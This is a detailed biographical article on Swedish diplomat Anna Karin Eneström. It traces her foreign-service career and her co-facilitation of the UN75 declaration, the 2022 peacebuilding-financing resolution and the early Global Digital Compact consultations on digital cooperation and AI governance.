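# Anna Karin Eneström: Swedish diplomat and co-facilitator of the UN Global Digital Compact

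## Education, the Swedish foreign service and her posts

Anna Karin Eneström, born in Karlstad in 1961, is a Swedish career diplomat. She has been ambassador to South Africa since 2025, and from 2019 to 2024 she was Sweden's Permanent Representative to the United Nations in New York. People outside diplomacy know her mostly for her work there co-leading the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence. On 19 September 2024 she sat on a panel called "Unlocking Cooperation: AI for All", according to the Carnegie Council's profile page, *Anna Karin Eneström*. Her background was in law, South Asia, European security policy and the UN, and none of her known earlier posts focused on technology.

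### How UN negotiations work

A Permanent Representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to the United Nations. The ambassador speaks and votes for the government in UN bodies, reports home, and directs the diplomats who follow the committees. Ambassadors are formally accredited when they present their credentials. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *New ambassadors to Sweden* (2026), defines the letter of credence as an authorisation from the ambassador's head of state, and adds that ambassadors who have presented it to Sweden's head of state "can fully represent their country". The UN has no head of state, so a new Permanent Representative presents credentials to the Secretary-General. This ceremony can take place weeks or months after the appointment, and the ambassador often starts work before it. This explains some of the apparent contradictions in Eneström's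 dates.

All member states sit in the General Assembly, which elects a President for one year. When the Assembly has decided to negotiate a declaration or similar text, the President usually appoints two Permanent Representatives as co-facilitators to run the talks and tells the other missions by letter. By custom, one co-facilitator comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

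The co-facilitators control the drafting. They hear what delegations want, then write the zero draft, the first full text that member states see. After each round of comments, they decide which proposals to include, merge or leave out. A delegation that wants a paragraph changed therefore has to persuade them, or gather enough allies that they cannot ignore the request. But they cannot impose anything, because the text ultimately belongs to the member states. A co-facilitator who favours her own government's position too visibly soon loses the trust that the job depends on.

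Once the co-facilitators think a draft is close enough to agreement, they can put it under a silence procedure, which means the text stands unless a state objects before a deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and sends them back to consultations. A government may dislike several paragraphs and still stay silent, because reopening one of them would invite everyone else to reopen theirs.

### From Uppsala to the head of the political department

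The main official account of her career is Sweden Abroad's *Bio Ambassador Anna Karin Eneström*, a page on the foreign ministry's website for embassies and missions, last updated on 8 January 2020. It gives a date for only one of her posts, New York, which she started in December 2019. The other years in the table come from lists of Swedish ambassadors and from government and embassy announcements, and some are inferred.

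| Dates | Post | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Not established | Master of Law, Uppsala University | |
| Not established | Counsellor and legal adviser, Swedish mission to the UN | |
| Not established | Minister counsellor and head of the political section, same mission | |
| Probably 2005–2006 | Deputy chef de cabinet to the President of the General Assembly | Inferred |
| Not established | Posting in Kenya | Place in the sequence also unknown |
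| 2007–2009 | Ambassador to Pakistan | |
| 2007–2008 | Ambassador to Afghanistan | Held together with Pakistan |
| 2009 | Special envoy for Afghanistan and Pakistan | End date not established |
| Between 2009 and 2014 | Ambassador to the EU Political and Security Committee | Inferred |
| Not established | Head of the secretariat for the Security Council candidacy | The vote was in June 2016 |
| Until 2019 | Director-General for Political Affairs | Start date not established |
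| Second half of 2019 | Deputy Permanent Representative to the UN | Probable, but absent from the official biography |
| December 2019 – 30 September 2024 | Permanent Representative to the UN | Credentials 6 January 2020 |
| Since 2025 | Ambassador to South Africa, and also to Botswana, Lesotho and Namibia | Credentials in South Africa 2 October 2025 |

Eneström first wanted to be a courtroom lawyer, according to Womanity, a programme on which Amaleya Goneos-Malka interviewed her after she moved to Pretoria. The programme's summary describes a diplomatic career of three decades, which would mean that she joined the foreign service around the mid-1990s, but three decades is a round figure and the actual year is unknown.

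Her first known UN post was as counsellor and legal adviser at the Swedish mission in New York. A legal adviser there typically follows the General Assembly's legal committee and treaty questions, and checks what proposed wording would commit the government to. She also served there as minister counsellor, a senior diplomatic rank, and head of the political section, which usually covers the Security Council and the Assembly's work on peace and security. The order of the two posts is inferred from Sweden Abroad's biography, which appears to list her jobs from the most recent backwards.

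She then served as deputy chef de cabinet to a President of the General Assembly. The chef de cabinet runs the President's staff, and the deputy helps to manage the negotiations that the President has started. Sweden Abroad does not name the President. He was probably Jan Eliasson, who presided from 13 September 2005 to 11 September 2006 (United Nations, *Past Presidents*) and was the first Swede to hold the post (RFE/RL, 2005). Presidents commonly bring in diplomats from their own foreign service, and his term ended shortly before Eneström's first firmly datable post began in 2007. Presidents also borrow staff from other countries, however, so this is not certain. If he was the President, she was in the office during the year in which the Assembly set up the Human Rights Council and the Peacebuilding Commission, after two of the harder UN negotiations of that decade.

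The posting in Kenya is the least documented part of her career. Womanity's summary says it deepened her commitment to multilateral cooperation but gives no year or title, and the official biography omits it. Anna Jardfelt, a later Swedish ambassador to Kenya, was at the same time Permanent Representative to the UN Environment Programme and UN-Habitat in Nairobi, but it is unknown whether Eneström's work in Kenya also involved the UN.

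In 2007 she succeeded Ann Wilkens as ambassador to both Pakistan and Afghanistan, a post Womanity describes as an ambassadorship in Pakistan "covering Afghanistan". Some lists end this period in 2008 and others in 2009 because the two accreditations ended separately. Svante Kilander took over the Afghan accreditation in 2008, and Eneström stayed on as ambassador to Pakistan until Ulrika Sundberg replaced her in 2009. Sweden had soldiers in northern Afghanistan in these years as part of the NATO-led force, so the Afghan side of the post concerned a military deployment as well as aid and ordinary diplomacy.

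Her next role, in 2009, was special envoy for the same two countries. A special envoy coordinates a government's policy on a conflict across several capitals and deals with other governments' envoys, but does not run an embassy. It is not clear when this assignment ended.

From there she went to Brussels as Sweden's ambassador to the EU's Political and Security Committee, on which each member state has one ambassador. The committee follows international crises, prepares common positions for the foreign ministers, and exercises political control over the EU's civilian and military missions. Her exact dates there are uncertain. According to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Sweden Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2020), Jardfelt held the Swedish seat from 2014 to 2017. Eneström therefore most likely left by 2014, and if the envoy role came first, she cannot have arrived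 long before the end of 2009.

### The Security Council candidacy

Back in Stockholm, Eneström headed the foreign ministry's secretariat for Sweden's candidacy to the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats rotate among member states for two-year terms, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes in a secret ballot of the General Assembly. Because every country's vote counts equally, a candidate has to approach nearly every government in the world, and it cannot check afterwards which ones kept their promises to vote for it.

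Sweden won a UN Security Council seat for the 2017–2018 term in the first round of voting in June 2016, "by a wide margin" according to the Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN's *Sweden in the UN Security Council*. Italy and the Netherlands, the other two candidates from the Western group, tied for the remaining seat and split the term.

It is harder to say how much of this was Eneström's doing. Sweden Abroad credits her with leading the successful candidacy, but according to Human Rights Estonia's *Carl Skau*, a conference biography, Skau, another Swedish diplomat, "headed the Swedish campaign to Security Council in 2015-2016". These accounts can both be true, since she may have run the secretariat while he directed the canvassing, or one may have followed the other. Biographies of this kind also tend to be generous to their subject. It is safe to say that she led the secretariat, but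 she is not the only person with a claim to have led the campaign.

She then became Director-General for Political Affairs, one of the most senior officials in the ministry. The Director-General oversees foreign and security policy across regions, advises the minister, and works out positions with counterparts in other capitals. She probably took the post after the 2016 vote, and her official biography lists it immediately before her New York posting. According to the Government of Sweden's *New UN Ambassador* (2015), her predecessor at the UN, Olof Skoog, had also been Director-General for Political Affairs and ambassador to the Political and Security Committee. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the government wanted security-policy generalists in New York.

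### New York, 2019–2024

Skoog left in late 2019 to become the European Union's ambassador to the UN, and the Swedish government announced Eneström as his successor on 5 December. She was the eighteenth person to hold the post since 1947 and the second woman, after Agda Rössel, who served from 1958 to 1964.

Sources differ on when Eneström became Permanent Representative. The Swedish mission gives December 2019, when she started work in the post, while other sources give 6 January 2020, when she presented her credentials and was formally accredited.

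Eneström may have been deputy before becoming Permanent Representative. *Permanent Representative of Sweden to the United Nations*, an online list of office-holders, has her as deputy for part of 2019 and cites the ministry's announcement of 5 December. It also cites the UN's directory of missions for July 2019, in which Irina Schoulgin Nyoni was still deputy, so Eneström could have held the post for about five months at most. Sweden Abroad's biography goes straight from Director-General to Permanent Representative, but an official biography might well leave out a short period as deputy before Skoog's departure.

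Eneström's last day as Sweden's Permanent Representative to the UN was 30 September 2024. Older versions of an online encyclopedia entry incorrectly give 2022 as the end of her UN service, but Sweden Abroad published a statement that she delivered as Permanent Representative on 27 June 2024, in the humanitarian debate of the UN's Economic and Social Council.

In between she co-facilitated three negotiations. The first was on the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, according to her Al Jazeera author page. The second was on peacebuilding financing and the third on the Global Digital Compact. She left New York eight days after member states adopted the Compact.

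The government named Nicola Clase to succeed Eneström on 18 April 2024, while the Compact talks were still going on. Clase came from the embassy in Finland and had earlier been ambassador to the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Sweden Presents Credentials*. On 2 July 2026 the government appointed Charlotte Kugelberg, a former judge and state secretary at the Ministry of Justice, to succeed Clase, according to *Charlotte Kugelberg appointed new Head of the Permanent Mission of Sweden* (2026), an announcement by the Swedish foreign ministry.

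### Pretoria, since 2025

It is unclear what Eneström did between October 2024 and the following spring. On 8 May 2025 the government announced her as ambassador to South Africa, where she replaced Håkan Juholt, a politician whom an earlier government had appointed.

Eneström's embassy serves four countries, and she had to present credentials in each. She presented them to President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa on 2 October 2025 and to President Duma Boko of Botswana on 2 March 2026. On 18 May 2026 the embassy announced the ceremony with King Letsie III of Lesotho, and on 15 June the one with President Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah of Namibia. More than a year passed between her appointment and the last of the four accreditations. The embassy also handles cooperation with the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation based in Gaborone, Botswana. Eneström still heads the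 mission, according to the Embassy of Sweden in Pretoria's *About us*, updated on 30 October 2026.

On Womanity she named her priorities as closer relations between Sweden and South Africa, support for Swedish companies, and the defence of multilateralism. She also wants to build on existing cooperation in education, research, and sexual and reproductive health and rights. These are largely the embassy's standing tasks. The embassy works with Business Sweden, whose trade commissioner is based in Johannesburg, to promote trade, and its development cooperation follows a Swedish regional strategy on sexual and reproductive health and rights for 2022–2026.

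Eneström drew several lessons from her years at the UN. She stressed listening, building relationships and relying on international law, and advised looking for common ground between the parties. She also addressed digital violence against women. She thought governments, technology companies and law enforcement all had responsibilities in this area, and she called for legislation and for holding perpetrators to account.

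## Sweden's ambassador to the UN: the anniversary declaration and peacebuilding finance

On 6 January 2020, the day Eneström presented her credentials as Permanent Representative, the President of the General Assembly, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande of Nigeria, announced that she and Alya Ahmed bin Saif Al-Thani of Qatar would co-facilitate a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. It was her first negotiation in the post. The date of the announcement comes from *Negotiations on UN75 declaration* (2020), a news report reposted by the International Environment Forum. *Qatar's Permanent Representative to Lead Negotiations on Statement of Commemoration* (2020), an announcement by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dated 23 January, seems to be a later report of the same appointment.

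### The UN75 declaration

In June 2019, the Assembly had called for a short, unifying text, agreed by consensus, with talks to finish by June 2020. The text was also to reflect the member states' "shared vision for a common future", a phrase that delayed the declaration a year later.

In a letter of 7 February, Eneström and Al-Thani asked delegations what the UN had achieved, what the next 25 years required, which global challenges mattered most, how the UN could deliver better, and how to build consensus. The first consultation took place in New York on 21 February. According to SDG Knowledge Hub (2020), a news service of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Eneström told delegations that their views diverged on some topics and that the co-facilitators would "hold the pen". She wanted a focused political message that people outside the UN could understand, written in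 the voice of the heads of state who would adopt it. Many governments asked for urgency on the UN's development goals, several wanted a more representative Security Council, and one delegate remarked that "this organization has enough documents". Artificial intelligence came up in the discussion of global challenges.

A week later the co-facilitators briefed stakeholders and urged them to lobby governments for a strong text. According to SDG Knowledge Hub, they also said that Secretary-General António Guterres hoped the declaration would call for the dialogue to continue after the anniversary, led by member states, by him or by an independent commission.

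The co-facilitators had planned to discuss an elements paper, an outline of the declaration, in early April. After the pandemic closed the meeting rooms, they collected written comments until 24 April instead and planned a zero draft and a virtual consultation for May. According to SDG Knowledge Hub's summary, the paper listed eleven topics that delegations had raised often, including new technologies and digitalisation. It described the anniversary as "not a time for celebration" and proposed ending the declaration by asking the Secretary-General to take the work forward.

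The co-facilitators shared a draft on 5 June and a revised one on 17 June. Most of the changes that SDG Knowledge Hub recorded made the language more cautious. The co-facilitators had first described terrorism as "among the most critical threats" to peace, but changed this to one of several "serious threats". They replaced a sentence requiring respect for the rules on the use of force with a general reference to the UN Charter, international law and Security Council resolutions. They also added a renewed call to reform three of the UN's principal organs.

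### Six states break the silence

The 17 June draft went straight into a silence procedure. It had a new clause near the end, "to realize our shared vision for a common future". On 23 June Jonathan Allen, the United Kingdom's acting ambassador, broke silence on behalf of his own country, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and India. They wanted the clause to refer to "a better future as envisaged in the preamble of the UN Charter".

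China was the reason for their letter, although the letter did not mention it. Indian officials told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the phrase deliberately echoed President Xi Jinping's "Community With a Shared Future for Mankind", and that political ideology did not belong in a UN document. They also complained that the phrase had appeared only in the final draft, when nobody could negotiate it any more. China replied that the phrase came from the Assembly's resolution of June 2019. Russia, Pakistan and Syria joined China in objecting to its removal.

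Both sides had a point. The phrase does appear in the 2019 terms, and UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, traced similar wording to the 1987 Brundtland report in its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*. It thought the objection trivial and was disappointed that Britain had led it. But a silence procedure works only if delegations already know what is in the text, and according to India, this clause was new to them. The co-facilitators circulated the draft with the clause. It is not known who asked them to include it, or whether they expected trouble.

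Muhammad-Bande then took over the search for a compromise. After talking to both sides, he proposed on 25 June that states should work "for the common future of present and coming generations". This wording kept "common future" and dropped "shared vision", and both sides could accept it. The new silence period ended on 26 June without an objection.

The text was still not settled, which is why some accounts date the agreement to June and others to July. One state, which SDG Knowledge Hub does not name, was unhappy with a sentence about cutting greenhouse gas emissions in line with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Muhammad-Bande changed the wording to "applicable State commitments to the Paris Agreement". UNA-UK objected that this could make the Paris Agreement look like no more than the targets each country sets for itself. On 7 July Muhammad-Bande told member states that they had reached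 consensus. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the talks "arduous" in *Led by Qatar's Representative, Intergovernmental Negotiations on UN Future Concluded* (2020). The co-facilitators had produced nearly all of the text, but Muhammad-Bande, as President, settled the two disputes that could have prevented agreement.

### What the declaration committed states to

The Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote on 21 September 2020, as the UN's catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the 75th anniversary of the United Nations* (2020) confirms. It is a political text, not a treaty, and its core is twelve short promises. States undertook to:

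- leave no one behind
- protect the planet
- promote peace and prevent conflicts
- abide by international law and ensure justice
- place women and girls at the centre
- build trust
- improve digital cooperation
- upgrade the United Nations
- ensure sustainable financing
- boost partnerships
- listen to and work with youth
- be prepared for future crises

Few of these are specific enough for anyone to check. One exception is the promise to pay UN dues "in full and on time".

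The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020) has one paragraph on digital cooperation. It opens with "We will improve digital cooperation" and then lists the risks of misuse: division, insecurity, inequality and harm to human rights. States said they must ensure safe and affordable digital access for all. The UN got a modest role, since it "can provide a platform for all stakeholders" to discuss these questions. The declaration does not mention artificial intelligence.

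The declaration's most consequential sentence was probably a request near the end. States asked the Secretary-General to report back before the Assembly's 75th session closed in September 2021, with recommendations "to advance our common agenda". This gave Guterres a mandate to propose new negotiations on almost any subject in the declaration, and he used it in Our Common Agenda. Eneström helped write the request, but the idea should not be credited to her, because Guterres had wanted some kind of follow-up since at least February 2020.

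### Who should pay for peacebuilding?

Her second negotiation was about financing peacebuilding, the UN's term for work that keeps countries from sliding into war or back into it, such as reconciliation programmes and support for local mediators. The UN's Peacebuilding Fund, which pays for some of this work, had relied on voluntary contributions since its creation. In March 2022 Guterres asked for $100 million a year from assessed contributions, the compulsory dues that the Assembly divides among all member states. Governments can stop voluntary donations at any time, but one that falls far enough behind on its dues can lose its vote in the Assembly.

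The proposal had strong support at a meeting in April 2022, according to the UN General Assembly President's summary, *High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly on Financing for Peacebuilding* (2022). But some speakers would accept assessed money only for the UN's core operating costs. Others complained that member states had too little say in how the Fund was run, or questioned the advisory group that oversees it. The Fifth Committee, which handles the Assembly's budget matters, took up the question in May but could not agree.

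On 20 May the President, by then Abdulla Shahid of the Maldives, appointed Eneström and Martin Kimani, Kenya's Permanent Representative, to negotiate a political outcome. The United Nations list of that session's co-facilitators records the appointment. Their zero draft, sent to the UN General Assembly (2022) in July, followed the Secretary-General's position on the main question. In September, states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Financing for peacebuilding* (2022), which was weaker than the draft on nearly every point involving an obligation.

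| Point | Zero draft, July 2022 | Adopted text, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions to the Fund | The Assembly "decides" that they "should be used" | The Assembly "affirms" that they "could be used", but not as a substitute for voluntary money |
| General pledge | Adequate, predictable and sustained financing | To "consider all options" for such financing |
| Target for the Fund | $500 million a year | No figure |
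| Share of development aid for peacebuilding | At least 20 per cent, as an encouragement | No figure |
| Control of the Fund | Fifth Committee to consider oversight | Also a review of the Fund's terms of reference and a geographically representative advisory group |
| Deadline for the Fifth Committee | Main part of the next session, in autumn 2022 | Any time in that session, which ran to September 2023 |

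The co-facilitators also removed the word "fragile" as a description of countries affected by conflict. Some states and regional groups disliked it because it recalled talk of failed states and the interventions that followed. Youssef Mahmoud of the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, argued in The Global Observatory that this early concession helped make consensus possible.

Eneström and Kimani put the final draft under the silence procedure on Friday 2 September, giving delegations until ten o'clock the following Tuesday to object. This time nobody did (Permanent Mission of Kenya to the United Nations, 2022). The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 8 September.

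Mahmoud called it the first unanimous agreement in the Assembly on using assessed funding for peacebuilding, and credited the two co-facilitators with forging a compromise between widely divergent views. That is fair, but the wording "could be used" left the Fifth Committee free to do nothing. States had accepted the principle but had not agreed on an amount, how to divide the bill, or who would supervise the spending. In *Statement on the occasion of the adoption of the intergovernmentally negotiated outcome*, Eneström (2022) carefully described the resolution as "a political signal" to the committee. A year later, Kenya and Sweden said in a joint statement that financing "remains a critical challenge".

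The Fifth Committee reached agreement in December 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Investing in prevention and peacebuilding* (2023) granted the Fund $50 million a year in assessed contributions from 2025, half of what Guterres had asked for. Half of the money is assessed on the scale for the UN's regular budget and half on the scale for peacekeeping, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more and poorer countries pay less. States also specified that the arrangement was exceptional and set no precedent. Guterres later told the Assembly that it had "decisively implemented a key tenet" of the 2022 resolution.

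Much less money has arrived than states promised. By the end of 2025, only $6 million of the first $50 million had reached the Fund because the UN was short of cash, according to the United Nations' *Peacebuilding Fund* (2026). Voluntary contributions fell from $170.8 million in 2022 to $132.3 million in 2025. Donors' expectation of assessed money probably doesn't explain the fall, since most of the drop came in 2023 and the Fifth Committee settled the matter only in the last days of that year.

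### Other roles at the UN

On 11 November 2019, some weeks before she became Permanent Representative, Eneström introduced the annual resolution on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes. The task fell to Sweden as chair of the agency's board, a role it held for the first time. The record, the UN General Assembly's *30th plenary meeting* (2019), does not give her title, but it shows her speaking for Sweden in New York, which makes it more likely that she served as deputy that autumn.

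In late 2021 she chaired the Credentials Committee, the nine-member body that examines who may represent each state in the Assembly. This is usually a formality, but that year the Taliban and Myanmar's military rulers both wanted to replace the ambassadors of the governments they had overthrown. A seat would have been a step towards international recognition. The committee, which included China, Russia and the United States, deferred both decisions. Eneström, a former ambassador to Kabul, presented its report, and the Assembly agreed to the deferral, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. The deferral left the existing ambassadors in place. Eneström declined to comment when reporters asked whether they would still represent their countries, Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported.

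Her longest side task was chairing the Liberia Configuration, the country's group within the Peacebuilding Commission, an advisory body of member states. Sweden has held the chair since 2012, according to allAfrica (2024), so Eneström inherited it with her post and passed it on to Nicola Clase. She led a delegation to Liberia from 5 to 9 June 2022, about two weeks after her appointment to the financing talks. It was the group's first in-person visit since the start of the pandemic, and the Permanent Mission of Liberia to the United Nations (2022) listed its main subjects as the upcoming elections, national reconciliation and women's rights. In 2023 she pressed for money to close a $25.5 million gap in the election budget. On 29 September, ten days before the vote, she convened ambassadors to review the preparations.

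Eneström also joined International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials who make public pledges on gender equality. She supported its pledges on gender-based violence and on balanced panels at public events. The network now lists her among its alumni, and in her entry she describes herself as "a proud feminist, representing a feminist government". She probably wrote that before October 2022, when a new Swedish government dropped the term "feminist foreign policy".

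## How she came to lead the Global Digital Compact talks, 2022–2023

In September 2021 Guterres responded to the request in the UN75 declaration with Our Common Agenda, a report of ninety proposals and recommendations, including one for a Global Digital Compact.

### One proposal among ninety

Guterres introduced the Compact in a short passage of the report on the internet, which he called a global public good whose governance had not kept pace. He suggested that governments, the UN, companies and civil society prepare the Compact together and agree on it at a Summit of the Future. It might cover internet access, the fragmentation of the internet, people's control over their data, human rights online, and accountability for discrimination and misleading content. He mentioned AI last, in a single sentence saying that the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to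 align it with shared global values.

The idea for this proposal largely predated the UN75 declaration, which gave Guterres an occasion to make it. His panel on digital cooperation had reported in June 2019, and he had published a road map on the subject in May 2020, according to the United Nations' *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All*. Our Common Agenda also renewed the call for assessed contributions to the Peacebuilding Fund, so both of Eneström's later negotiations took up proposals from the same report.

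The Secretary-General can propose a negotiation, but member states have to agree to hold it. The UN's catalogue entry for *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* lists Sweden as one of eight countries that put forward the first draft of the resolution, with Denmark, Fiji, Georgia, Mexico, Qatar, Rwanda and Singapore. Qatar had been Sweden's partner on the UN75 declaration, and Rwanda would become its partner on the Compact.

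The eight wanted to ask Guterres to "initiate follow-up action". Other governments were more careful, and the final version asked him only to "inform Member States" and consult them on his proposals, according to IISD's *UNGA adopts way forward on proposals for Our Common Agenda*. By then 126 governments had put their names to it. Pakistan hoped states could decide on each proposal separately, and Belarus wanted "unhurried" negotiations.

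The UN General Assembly adopted *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* by consensus on 15 November 2021 as resolution 76/6. The resolution does not mention the Compact. In it, states only called on the Assembly's President to start a process in which they could consider "the various proposals". Eneström was appointed under this mandate almost a year later.

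### Why Eneström?

On 27 October 2022 Csaba Kőrösi, then President of the General Assembly, appointed Eneström and Claver Gatete, Rwanda's Permanent Representative, as co-facilitators for the Compact. No public explanation of the choice has come to light from Kőrösi or the Swedish government. The United Nations list of that session's appointments gives only the names, the date and the resolution. The Government of Sweden's *World's first framework for digital governance adopted by UN* (2024) credits Sweden and Zambia with leading the negotiations but does not explain how Sweden got the role. At a consultation in April 2023, Kőrösi (2023) thanked the two ambassadors for "their commitment and efforts" in the work already under way. It is not known whether his letter of appointment gave a reason.

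Kőrösi's successor, Dennis Francis, did name two criteria when he made his own appointments a year later. In a letter published by the United Nations (2023), he wrote that he had paid "due respect to gender balance and geographical representation". The appointments for the three Summit of the Future negotiations fit these criteria. Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia led the talks on the Pact for the Future, and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica led those on a Declaration on Future Generations. Each pair, like Eneström and Gatete, consisted of a woman from a rich European country and a man from a developing one. Kőrösi had appointed the same four ambassadors to these two texts between October 2022 and March 2023, but his other appointments followed this pattern less consistently. For example, Guyana and Thailand shared the talks on universal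 health coverage, and several pairs consisted of two men.

The usual pairing may explain why Kőrösi wanted a country like Sweden, but the most likely reason he chose Eneström herself is her experience. She had already co-facilitated two negotiations that ended in consensus, the second only seven weeks earlier. Presidents also seem to go back to ambassadors who have done such work before. On 20 October Kőrösi had given Al-Thani, Eneström's partner on the UN75 declaration, a role in negotiating a declaration on the UN's development goals. Mitchell Fifield of Australia had two assignments in the same session. This is inference, however, and availability or a request from the Swedish government could have mattered just as much.

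Sweden and Rwanda had both sponsored the first draft of resolution 76/6, which may also have counted in their favour. But sponsorship cannot have been a requirement, because Kőrösi chose the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia to prepare the Summit itself, and neither country was among the eight original sponsors.

Technical expertise is a less convincing explanation. Gatete was an economist who had been governor of Rwanda's central bank, finance minister and infrastructure minister, according to the United Nations' *Claver Gatete* (2023). Eneström had no known background in technology either. The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported their consultations.

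### The consultations of 2023

The co-facilitators spent the first half of 2023 consulting, before drafting began. On 16 January, Eneström and Gatete (2023) sent member states a road map: consultations until June, an issues paper over the summer, and negotiations from the end of the year. They met member states on 30 January. On 3 February they heard from civil society, young people and academics, and on 10 February from companies and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running).

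The next meetings were "deep dives", each on a single theme, at which invited experts introduced the subject before delegations and stakeholders commented. On 22 February Eneström and Gatete (2023) announced eight themes, which they said reflected the views expressed in the first meetings. The themes also closely follow the list of issues that the January road map took from Our Common Agenda. The table matches the two lists and adds the dates from the United Nations' timeline, *Global Digital Compact*.

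| Issue in the January road map | Theme of the deep dive | Date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect all people to the internet | Digital inclusion and connectivity | 27 March |
| Avoid internet fragmentation | Internet governance | 13 April |
| Protect data | Data protection | 24 April |
| Apply human rights online | Human rights online | 8 May |
| Promote regulation of artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies | 25 May, morning |
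| Accountability for discrimination and misleading content | Digital trust and security | 25 May, afternoon |
| Digital commons as a global public good | Global digital commons | 14 June, morning |
| Sustainable Development Goals, as a basis for the whole | Accelerating progress on the Goals | 14 June, afternoon |

Guterres's report therefore set most of the agenda, though member states were free to reject his answers. The change of wording on AI matters a little, because "promote regulation" implies that AI should be regulated, while the title of the deep dive left that question open.

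The co-facilitators also looked for views outside New York. The programme for *Global Digital Compact Informal Roundtable discussions* (2023) lists both of them for a meeting in Geneva on 13 March, hosted by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The schedule included 45 minutes for civil society and 45 for companies and the technical community.

Eneström described the process that spring in a video address to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *Remarks on the ongoing process of the UN Global Digital Compact*, by Eneström and Gatete, is undated, but in it she said that the deep dives would continue "throughout the Spring". She said that the UN and its members needed to keep up with technology, and that cooperation was crucial to make sure technology served humanity and did not work against it. Most of the speech was about procedure. She listed AI as one of the eight themes but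 did not say how it should be governed.

### Civil society loses half its time

She also told UNCTAD that the co-facilitators had tried to make the consultations as "inclusive, transparent, and meaningful as possible". A few weeks later, some participants disagreed. On 2 May, Eneström and Gatete (2023) cut each remaining deep dive from a full day to half a day because the earlier ones had not taken the whole day. They hoped shorter meetings would keep member states engaged.

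On 24 May, 35 organisations sent the two ambassadors a letter of complaint, which ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, published as *UN* (2023). The signatories accepted that earlier sessions had ended early. But civil society groups had mostly spoken near the end, often around the fourth hour, and meetings now lasted only three hours. At the session on human rights online, some groups with confirmed speaking slots never got to speak. The signatories asked for clear rules on the order of speakers, reserved time for civil society, a summary of each meeting and the publication of written statements.

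The complaint was reasonable, and so was the co-facilitators' wish not to keep delegations in half-empty meetings. But shortening the sessions without changing the order of speakers mostly disadvantaged the people who spoke last. In October Eneström acknowledged part of the problem, saying that it had been a challenge to find enough time and space for every voice while many other meetings were going on in New York.

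### The session on artificial intelligence

The deep dive on AI took place on the morning of 25 May, the day after the civil society letter. The February plan had scheduled it for a full day on 2 June, but it was given three hours, with speakers limited to three minutes each. In their invitation, Eneström and Gatete (2023) named Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and a representative of Microsoft as briefers. They asked both to introduce the subject broadly and not to speak only for their own organisations.

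The invitation had three guiding questions. The first was how to get from principles to practical measures for applying AI in different contexts, and how to align those measures. The second was how regulators and innovators could work together on new technologies while protecting "human and planetary safety, human agency, and fundamental rights". The third was how to make AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals.

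In these questions, the co-facilitators assumed that AI needed some kind of guidance and gave roughly equal space to safety and development. They did not directly ask whether the UN should set up new bodies for AI, which became a central part of the Compact the following year, though governments could still raise the idea.

### What the issues paper said about AI

On 1 September the co-facilitators sent member states the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (2023), their assessment of what they had heard. It was a three-page letter, not a draft agreement. They began with AI, writing that in January they could not have imagined how technology would "capture the public imagination" during the year.

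The paragraph on AI was cautiously worded. Participants had acknowledged that AI could raise productivity and speed up progress on the development goals, and saw a need for a common understanding of the risks. Some had "mentioned" regulation, standards or guardrails as possible ways to deal with certain dangers. The paper placed more emphasis on a human-centred approach and on matching rules to the level of risk.

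In papers like this, delegations can judge from small differences in wording how much agreement the authors see. Eneström and Gatete reported "broad consensus" that the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, should keep its role. On digital trust and security they saw "convergence". They wrote only that regulation of AI had been "mentioned", which suggests they did not yet see enough support to build on. They proposed no scientific panel or intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They reported a need to fill gaps in international cooperation, but also a demand that the Compact not duplicate existing UN forums.

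Also on 1 September, the General Assembly decided that the Compact would become an annex to the Pact for the Future if governments could agree on it.

### A new partner, and the question of who decides

Gatete left before the negotiations. On 6 October 2023 Guterres announced Gatete's appointment as head of the UN Economic Commission for Africa in Addis Ababa. Four days later Francis reappointed Eneström, this time with Chola Milambo, Zambia's Permanent Representative. The other four ambassadors working on texts for the Summit also kept their roles, so little can be inferred about Eneström in particular from her reappointment.

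Francis's letter names Sweden and Zambia as the pair for the new period. The Internet Governance Forum (2023) also addressed a letter of 16 October to Eneström and Milambo as co-facilitators and to Gatete as the "outgoing" one. In that letter, the Forum offered to take on the Compact's periodic review, months before the Compact had a text. Some accounts get the change of co-facilitators wrong. A timeline by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, names Rwanda and Zambia, which never led the talks together.

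By this time Guterres had published his own detailed proposals in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). The brief was dated 25 April and meant to help states prepare for the Summit. It covered the digital divide, a safe and open online space, and "governing artificial intelligence (AI) for humanity", in the words of Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*. It also suggested objectives and actions, which made it look more like a possible agreement than the issues paper did.

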